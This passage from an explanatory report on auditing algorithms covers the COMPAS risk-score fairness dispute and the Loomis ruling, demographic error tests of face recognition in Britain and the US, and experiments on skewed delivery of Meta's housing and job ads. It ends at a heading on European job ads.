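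The choice of fairness measure should depend on what happens to people with high scores. If a high score means jail, false positives are people locked up needlessly, and ProPublica's measure captures a serious harm that Northpointe's leaves out. If a high score means a place in a treatment programme, missing someone who needs help may be worse than enrolling someone who doesn't. Amsterdam faced a similar choice when it built a model to detect welfare fraud.

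### Rearrest is not the same as crime

Both sides used arrests as a proxy for crime, much as the hospital score used cost as a proxy for illness. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people recorded as not reoffending had probably committed crimes without being caught. The police also arrest innocent people, who then count as reoffenders.

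Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods. In each, a risk score flags 240 of the reoffenders and 120 of the other 600 people, so its true precision is 67% and its false positive rate is 20%. The police catch three-quarters of reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and half in the second, whether or not the score flagged them. An auditor using arrest records would find a precision of 50% in the first neighbourhood and 33% in the second, and false positive rates of 26% and 30%. The score would seem biased against the second neighbourhood on both measures, even though it treats the two identically.

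Using rearrest to measure reoffending can also hide a real bias. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, a score calibrated for rearrest overstates how much crime Black defendants commit compared with white defendants who have the same score. That would undermine Northpointe's defence. Counting undetected crime would also change ProPublica's false positive rates, in a direction that depends on how much of it there was in each group. Neither side could correct its figures without data on crimes that never led to an arrest.

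### State v. Loomis and the trade secret

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three COMPAS risk scales. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

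Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. Northpointe treats the weights in its formula as a trade secret, so he could not test whether the score was accurate. In July 2016, two months after ProPublica published its audit, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. The court reasoned that Loomis had seen the scores and could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history that came with them. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

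The ruling did restrict how judges may use the score. They may consider it, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Any report to a judge that contains a COMPAS score must carry written warnings that the weights are secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its maker did not develop it for sentencing. Another required warning is that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The court cited ProPublica's audit among these studies, so the audit helped change what Wisconsin judges are told, although it did not change the score itself.

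Justice Abrahamson joined the ruling but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but got few answers. The parties disagreed about how it used a defendant's sex. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Checking the answers on a form is a weak safeguard if nobody can tell how those answers affect the result. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after an error on his COMPAS form. He found the error afterwards but could not show that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret.

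### The case for simple published models

Rudin and colleagues argue that courts do not need secret formulas. Several studies, including some on the Broward County data, found that simple models based on age and criminal record predict rearrest as accurately as complicated ones. One such model predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The researchers do not recommend that rule, but anyone can see what it does and object to it. Data-entry mistakes are also easier to find in a simple model. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about three in four forms with 137 entries will contain at least one error.

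They also tried to reconstruct COMPAS. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which risk falls in a straight line with age, but the Broward County scores followed a curve. The researchers believe this undermines another of ProPublica's findings, that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score even after adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so a poor adjustment for age could make race seem to matter more than it does. ProPublica's published model used three age bands, not the straight line the researchers say it assumed. Bands are a weaker assumption, but ones as wide as 25 to 45 can still hide differences in age.

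Northpointe's answers appear in Rudin, Wang and Coker's *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), a reply to their critics. The company said that the formula in the guide was an informal description, that its risk scores use only some of the 137 items, and that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the variables and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 items, but pointed out that the agency's access does not help the defendant.

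Other critics questioned whether simple models are good enough. Shawn Bushway objected that a score based on criminal history leaves out what people have done since, such as taking part in a programme to prepare for release. Rudin and colleagues agreed that this matters, but noted that reliable data are often missing. A judge who knows what the score includes can take such activities into account more sensibly. Greg Ridgeway pointed out that COMPAS also assesses needs, which may require more questions than predicting arrests does.

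If free models predict just as well as COMPAS, the main argument for secrecy, that companies will not invest in tools their competitors can copy, is weak here. But people would still have to choose which kind of fairness a published model should meet. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

### What the public records could not show

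ProPublica had the scores and later arrests, but not the model or most of the questionnaire answers. When Rudin and colleagues tried to assemble the inputs from public sources, they could find none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on drug use. The reporters could therefore measure a gap but could not trace it to particular questions, weights or data-entry errors. Obermeyer's team, by contrast, had the hospital score's inputs and could identify its label as the cause.

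Public records also could not show how much a score had influenced a judge, or whether people who stayed in jail would have reoffended if released. The dispute was mostly about Black and white defendants, but *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) later presented evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants.

### COMPAS in 2026

COMPAS remains in use, and its weights are still proprietary. Severson's draft study, dated January 2026, covers a jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico. Staff there use COMPAS within 72 hours of admission to help decide whether an inmate needs minimum, medium or maximum security. They overrode its recommendation in about 4.8% of cases.

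The jail commissioned the study to check whether the scores still predicted misconduct. Jackson and Mendoza did the previous check in 2020. They also represented Northpointe in the exchange with Rudin and colleagues. Severson examined 40,170 bookings from 2021 to 2024 and set out to compare results by age and sex. The study's description of the inmates does not give their race.

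## Face recognition: testing by outsiders and by governments

Face recognition is easier to test than risk scores such as COMPAS. An auditor can photograph volunteers and know who is in each picture, whereas auditors of risk scores have to use rearrest as a stand-in for crime. Academics and government laboratories have run such tests and found large differences in accuracy by race, sex and age.

### Classifying, verifying and searching

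People use "face recognition" loosely for three tasks. Classification assigns a face to a category, such as male or female, without identifying the person, so its mistakes are wrong categories rather than false matches. Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with their passport photograph. A false match there lets an impostor through. Identification searches a database for the person in a picture, and a false match means the software has returned the wrong person.

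A person wrongly matched in a police search may become a suspect. This risk falls on people in the database when detectives compare a face from CCTV with custody photographs, and on passers-by when a street camera compares them with a watchlist.

For verification and identification, the software converts each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It then scores how similar two templates are and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed matches.

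Searching a database is riskier than checking one identity because each search involves many comparisons. If two different people have a chance f of scoring above the threshold, and the database holds N photographs, the chance of at least one false match is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in a million, a false match is very unlikely at a passport gate, but the chance rises to 1% in a search of 10,000 photographs and 63% in a search of a million. A British test of NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC, fits this pattern. According to Computer Weekly, the software falsely matched one person in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 faces, and one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000.

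### One threshold for everyone

Developers train the software on photographs of many people. The training program adjusts the model until photographs of the same person get similar templates and photographs of different people get dissimilar ones. If the collection includes few Black women, the program has few examples of what distinguishes one Black woman from another, and their templates may end up too similar.

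A single threshold then produces more false matches for some groups than for others. Suppose a database holds 20,000 photographs from each of two groups, and that the share of pairs of different people scoring above the threshold is one in a million in group A and ten in a million in group B. Counting only matches within a group, a search for someone who is not in the database has a 2% chance of a false match if the person is in group A and an 18% chance if the person is in group B.

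Separate thresholds could equalize these rates, but they raise the same legal problem as separate COMPAS cutoffs, and the software would first have to classify each face by race or sex. The alternative is to raise the threshold for everyone until false matches are rare in every group, and accept that the software will miss more true matches.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) was the first audit of commercial face classification to compare results by both skin type and sex. It began with two photo collections that researchers used as benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so a product could do badly on darker skin and still get a good overall result.

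The researchers built a more balanced test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist helped label skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale used in medicine, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as darker-skinned. They then submitted the portraits to products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. They had only black-box access, but that was enough to count how often each product got a person's sex wrong.

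| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Comparing results only by skin tone or only by sex would have hidden how badly the products did on darker-skinned women. Face++ even made slightly fewer mistakes on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. The results apply only to guessing sex from a good portrait, so a police force cannot use them to estimate how often a database search will return the wrong person.

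### The effect of naming companies

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the first audit named the three companies (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Error rate for darker-skinned women | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
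| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, had error rates close to those found in the first audit. This difference suggests that publicity pushed the named companies to fix a problem they could have found themselves.

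The comparison is not conclusive. The auditors did not test Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so those companies may also have improved, from a worse start. The named companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors would use and may have tuned their products to such images. Even so, the size and speed of the changes make it hard to argue that the gaps were technically unavoidable.

### NIST's standing tests

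The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing programme that tests matching algorithms. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on large collections of government photographs that the developers do not have. This makes it much harder to tune a product to the test.

In 2019 NIST published a study of demographic differences in 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using more than 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have this large gap between Asian and white faces, which is consistent with training photographs affecting error rates, although NIST did not test this directly.

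The best identification algorithms did much better. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that their differences in false positives between demographic groups were "undetectable". The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* counts six suppliers in this group, including suppliers to the FBI and US border control. The association argues that bias therefore cannot be inherent in the technology. That is a fair conclusion about what developers can achieve, but a buyer still needs results for the specific product and version being sold.

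NIST still accepts new submissions to its demographic test, which breaks down false matches by region of origin, sex and age. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes clear gains by the German company Cognitec between its 2018 and 2024 submissions. Errors were most common for older West African women. Cognitec had made no newer submission when the British tests came out in late 2025, although it had already put a newer algorithm on the market.

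Vendors still quote the 2019 range in 2026. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), for example, warns that false positives can differ tenfold or a hundredfold between groups. But the range describes a group of algorithms from 2019 and doesn't show how a current product performs.

### The British police database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database and run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office, the interior ministry, supplies Cognitec's search software to the police. It commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software independently, and published the results in December 2025.

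The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). The laboratory photographed them in the style of custody pictures, on a smartphone and with an ordinary camera, and collected selfies. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. The database also contained a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where anyone the software returned was a false match.

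When the volunteer was in the database and the laboratory set no threshold, the correct person ranked first in all but three searches. These results showed no racial gap. The gap appeared in searches for people who were not in the database. The table gives the share of those searches that produced a false match at each threshold. Its last row gives the share of correct matches found.

| Person in the searched photograph | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
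|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct matches found, all groups | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

Press reports noted that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio is correct at a threshold of 0.80, but the rate for white women is probably based on one or two searches. At 0.70, the ratio is only about five, though the absolute gap is far larger, at 57 percentage points. The false match rate at 0.80 also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

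At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software missed more people. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. The laboratory treats a miss as less serious for the person in the photograph, since police carry on as if that person were not in the database, but a miss can still leave a crime unsolved.

False matches are usually of the same race and sex as the person in the searched photograph, so each group's share of them also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated what would happen at a threshold of 0.70 if searches reflected recent arrests. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the people wrongly returned as the top match. White men made up 69% of arrests and would be 29% of those wrongly returned. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women's share would be 37%. The laboratory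 points out that the mix of people searched for can therefore matter more than the software's own bias.

### What police knew, and the threshold they chose

Signs of the problem had appeared long before the results came out. After an upgrade in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. Wilding and Boffey report this history in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. They obtained internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces.

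Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but it reversed the order the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%.

In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine-tenths of the false matches and lost fewer than 2% of the correct ones. The police figures suggest a much greater loss in real use, probably because CCTV pictures are worse and produce lower scores. But some of the lost leads must have been false matches, and without knowing how many, nobody can tell how much useful information the police lost.

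The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold is in use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting, the search finds the right person in over 99% of cases if that person is in the database. The laboratory's search reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, where the racial gaps were clear. The Home Office described the gaps as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

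Regulators could not question the decision. Parallel Parliament's *Police* records that ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, did not learn of it until late November 2025. The ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), whose members oversee local forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

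The laboratory, which was independent of both Cognitec and the police, found the fault. But the Home Office controlled publication, and the public report came out more than a year after police chiefs were warned.

### The replacement and the 2026 inspection

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, a French company. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same photographs. Across a range of thresholds, the software found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no matches for those who were not.

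At a much lower threshold, which produced false matches in 5% of searches, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The differences by race could have been due to chance, though the differences by age probably were not. Idemia's algorithm clearly did better than Cognitec's, but its fairness also depends on the threshold. If a strict threshold gives police too few leads from poor pictures, they will face the same temptation to lower it.

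The Home Office planned to start operational tests in early 2026. It has also relied on human checks throughout. Under its rules, a match counts as intelligence, not evidence, and a trained operator and an investigator must review it and look for other evidence.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that these checks sometimes fail. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and some acted on matches without making enough further enquiries. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Police had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, exposing the people in them to false matches.

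The same month, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promised a law on police face recognition and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The ICO has audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The EU already classes many biometric systems as high-risk, and Verma and colleagues describe a role for outside assessors before such systems go into use.

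### From the laboratory to the street

The British volunteers faced the camera or took their own selfies, and the laboratory discarded blurred smartphone pictures, but detectives often have a blurred image of a face seen from above. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate when they compared a posed photograph with a visa photograph, but none reached that level when one of the pictures was unposed and showed the face turned or partly hidden.

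The photographs in the database can also be poor. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Only about 2% produced a match, and Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a sizeable portion of custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 were unsuitable for face matching. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's, which gives every search more chances to find a lookalike. The laboratory's percentages are therefore better evidence of differences between groups than of how many false matches police get.

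A vendor's best result may also come from software that the police do not have. The laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's product because the police were using it, but the company was selling version 5.9, which had a newer algorithm. The vendor's latest NIST entry would therefore have covered different software from the version the police used.

Accuracy tests also do not measure whom officers choose to scan. South Wales Police let officers photograph people with a smartphone and search for them with NeoFace software. The National Physical Laboratory had earlier found settings at which NeoFace gave equitable results by sex and ethnicity. Yet people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers selected in 2025, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People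 at 24%* (2026). The numbers are small, at 271 people, and some of the difference may have an explanation that is not in the figures. But even software with identical error rates for every group would not change that difference.

### A wrongful arrest, and the case against accurate searches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A face recognition search using a blurry still from the security video had returned his old driving licence photograph. Detectives then showed a photo line-up that included him to a security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft, and she picked him out. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

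The software had chosen Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and the contractor then judged the same resemblance, so the line-up did not independently confirm the match. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone or hold a line-up based on a face search alone.

British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, according to documents Wilding and Boffey obtained. This is weak reassurance because, as Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says, police do not log their use of these searches, so people may become suspects without learning why. Forces also do not know how many people officers have questioned after a false match. Live cameras have caused harm short of arrest. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says London police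 detained him for 30 minutes after a camera wrongly identified him.

*Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that police use of face recognition is too dangerous even if the technology is fully accurate. A perfect search would still let police identify everyone at a demonstration from a photograph. Police leaders reply that face searches help them find violent offenders, and the Home Office adds that the searches can identify missing or dead people when other methods fail. Both sides could accept the same test results and still disagree about when police should be allowed to search.

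*A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, is designed to help outsiders assess whether police use of face recognition in England and Wales is legal and ethical, as well as how well the software works. An auditor can therefore find fault with a deployment even when every group has the same error rate.

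## Meta's delivery of housing and job advertisements

Auditors can test how Facebook distributes advertisements by buying ads, because Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw each ad and where they were. Researchers who bought ads for jobs and homes found that some reached mostly men and others mostly Black users, even though all the ads targeted the same mixed audience. Such skew is hard to notice without a test, because a woman who never sees a job ad has no rejection to report.

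### How an ad reaches a user

An advertiser writes the ad, chooses a picture and describes the audience, such as all adults within 30 miles. The advertiser also sets a budget and a goal, such as clicks. From then on, Facebook decides who in that audience sees the ad. Whenever there is room for an ad on a user's screen, Facebook runs an auction among all the ads whose audience includes that user, usually bidding on the advertisers' behalf. The ad with the highest total value wins:

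total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants. Software run by Meta, Facebook's owner, sets all three terms, and advertisers cannot see them.

Suppose a garage advertises for a mechanic and targets everyone nearby. Facebook bids $5 for a click, and its model predicts a 2% chance that Tom will click and a 1% chance that Sara will. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 10 cents in the auction for Tom and 5 cents in the auction for Sara. If a shoe ad is worth 7 cents in both, Tom sees the job ad and Sara sees the shoe ad. Sara may be a trained mechanic, but the model has learned from past behaviour that women click on such ads less often.

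Prices can also skew delivery. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an ad with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for women, even if women and men are equally likely to click on it. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this by running identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men in the audience fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones.

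In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped US advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. That prevents an employer from excluding women on purpose, but it does not change the auction. Ali and colleagues point out that the change may even give the auction more influence over who sees an ad, because a wider audience leaves Facebook more people to choose from.

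### Buying ads to see who gets them

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. In their main experiments, they ran several ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and varied only the content and the page each ad linked to. Because all the ads faced the same competition, differences in who saw them had to come from how Facebook treated the content.

Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers used location as a proxy. North Carolina's public voter records list each voter's name, address and race. The researchers uploaded a list of about 900,000 white voters from the media regions around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham, and about 890,000 Black voters from other regions, including Charlotte and Greensboro. Facebook matched the names to accounts and later reported how many people had seen each ad in each region. Someone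 who saw an ad in Charlotte was almost certainly one of the Black voters on the list. About 10% of views came from outside the chosen regions, and the researchers could not assign a race to those.

The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Housing ads showed little difference by sex, but the estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. The researchers also reran the housing ads with the regions of the Black and white voters swapped, so that local differences in demand for housing would not be mistaken for racial ones.

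To test whether Facebook was simply learning from the reactions of the first people who saw each ad, the researchers made pictures of stereotypically male and female subjects 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the image file still contained the picture. When the target audience was all US users, the ads with invisible "male" pictures reached an audience that was about 60% men, and those with invisible "female" pictures about 45%, much the same as the visible versions. Since users could not see the pictures, Facebook's software must have classified them and predicted who would be interested.

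These results come from the researchers' own ads, so they cannot show how skewed job ads on Facebook are in general. But they undermine the company's defence at the time. Facebook had argued in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible" for where their ads appeared, and it said that the federal housing department had no evidence that Facebook's delivery system created discrimination.

### Separating skew from qualifications

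Facebook could still argue that more men than women are qualified for lumber work, and US law lets advertisers prefer people with qualifications a job genuinely requires. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed an experiment to rule out this explanation. They advertised pairs of real jobs that required similar skills but were at companies with different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and for Instacart, a grocery delivery service where more than half were women. The other pairs were software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller.

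Both ads in a pair ran at the same time to the same audience, with neutral wording and pictures. Anyone qualified for one job was about equally qualified for the other, so a system that considered only qualifications should have shown both ads to the same proportion of women. The researchers tested whether the difference was larger than chance would produce, using

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

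where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among those who saw each ad, s is the share for both ads combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views. A value above 1.96, in either direction, counts as significant. If 1,000 people saw each ad and the shares were 50% and 40%, Z would be about 4.5.

On Facebook, men made up a significantly larger share of the audience for the Domino's ad than for the Instacart ad. The same test found no significant skew on LinkedIn. Some of the ads had only a few hundred views, however. With 340 views each, a gap of less than about seven percentage points would not be statistically significant, so the LinkedIn result is better evidence against a large skew than against a small one. It still suggests that a company can deliver job ads without reproducing the existing division of labour as strongly as Facebook did.

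Imana and colleagues note that US employment law may not cover advertising platforms. It is also unclear who is legally responsible when an advertiser asks for clicks and the platform finds them mainly among men.

### The 2022 settlement

Housing law produced the first enforceable limits on skewed delivery. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, after an investigation by the federal housing department. According to the Justice Department's web page on the case, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits when choosing who would see housing ads. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It later extended VRS voluntarily to job and credit ads.

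VRS compares two groups of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people who see this particular ad. Meta counts impressions, meaning the number of times an ad appears on a screen. For each group g, it calculates Eg, the group's share of all ad impressions in the eligible audience, and Dg, its share of this ad's impressions. The variance is

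variance = ½ Σ |Eg − Dg|

with the sum taken over all groups. If men and women each have half of the eligible impressions, but men get 40% of this ad's and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. That is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to remove the gap.

Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode. While an ad runs, VRS periodically measures the variance and raises or lowers the bids for different users to reduce it. The part that adjusts bids receives a general summary of each user that leaves out their sex and race.

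The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the agreed targets in a letter to the court. The table shows what share of housing ads had to stay within each limit.

| Limit on variance | Ads with over 1,000 impressions, by April 2023 | Ads with over 1,000 impressions, by December 2023 | Ads with at least 300 impressions, by December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex: 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Sex: 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
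| Race: 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Race: 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

Even under the final targets, almost one in five of the larger ads could exceed the 10% limit for race, by any amount.

### The outside reviewer

The settlement also required an outside reviewer to check Meta's figures. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse totals for each housing ad, with impressions broken down by group. In its first report, Guidehouse described testing Meta's calculations, including the estimates of race, on artificial data it had created itself. A later report also covered how Meta sampled the eligible audience.

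These checks could catch a mistake in Meta's calculations, but the reviewer could do little to confirm that the totals were accurate because it did not run test ads and had no direct access to Meta's internal data. Meta also added random noise to the figures to protect users' privacy, which would have made a discrepancy harder to interpret. The reviewer received no data on what VRS cost advertisers.

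### What the agreed measure leaves out

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent test of VRS. The researchers first examined the settlement's terms and found three weaknesses in them.

Because the measure counts impressions, not people, Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman and record no variance between the sexes. Counting reach, the number of different people who see an ad, would reveal the difference.

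The targets also give every ad above the minimum size equal weight, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, so Meta could meet them while leaving its largest ads uncorrected. The researchers estimated the possible effect using public data on about 33,000 political ads. If Meta exempted the largest 19%, the share allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race, 79% of impressions would go uncorrected. Housing ads may follow a different pattern. The researchers had no evidence that Meta exempts its largest ads, but the reviewer's checks would not reveal it if Meta did.

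The third weakness is that Meta can close a gap by levelling down, which means showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other. A measure fixed in advance can leave out things that matter just as easily when a statute sets it, as in New York City's law on hiring tools.

### The 2025 experiments

To measure the effect of VRS, Imana and colleagues ran two copies of each ad, one with the system and one without. Meta applies VRS automatically to any ad that the advertiser labels as housing. Its rules require the label on housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and labelled one copy of each as housing. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The target audiences, again taken from North Carolina's voter records, had 7,500 people from each of four groups: Black women,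 Black men, white women and white men. Six ads, separate tests for race and sex, and three repetitions made 36 pairs.

VRS did what the settlement required. It reduced variance by race from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in every test and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without VRS, so the system had less to correct.

The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up by averaging the results of the ads that used VRS. This is partly circular, because it assumes that VRS works. But their estimate, 42% Black and 45% male, was close to the make-up of the accounts Meta had matched to the researchers' lists, which supports it.

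However, on average, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less often with VRS than without it, which is an example of levelling down. The two copies of each ad went to different sets of people, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the individual results. The ads were also small and did not offer housing, so the percentages may not hold for a large landlord's campaign.

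VRS seemed much weaker for job and credit ads, for which Meta had no legal targets. The researchers labelled the hair product ad as a job ad and then as a credit ad. Its audience was 55–60% Black, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% without VRS. They tested only one ad this way, but the result suggests that Meta's voluntary extension of the system did not provide the same protection.

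Finally, the researchers tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 into four budgets of $5 and running separate ads for each combination of race and sex. In most comparisons this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person, so balanced delivery does not require the loss of reach. Advertisers could not easily use the method themselves, because they seldom know their audience's race and the settlement barred Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting by protected traits. Meta could divide the budgets for them, as the researchers suggest, but it would have to sort individual users by estimated race, which raises the same legal difficulty as separate COMPAS cutoffs.

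### After June 2026

The settlement put Meta under court oversight and regular review through 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the agreed targets. Unless a court extends that term, the targets and the reviewer's checks end with it, and Meta can choose whether to keep VRS for housing ads, as it already could for job and credit ads. It is unclear whether Meta still applies the system to housing ads, and at what strength. An outsider could find out by repeating the 2025 experiments, which needed only an advertiser's account and a few hundred dollars' worth of ads per round.

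### Job ads in Europe

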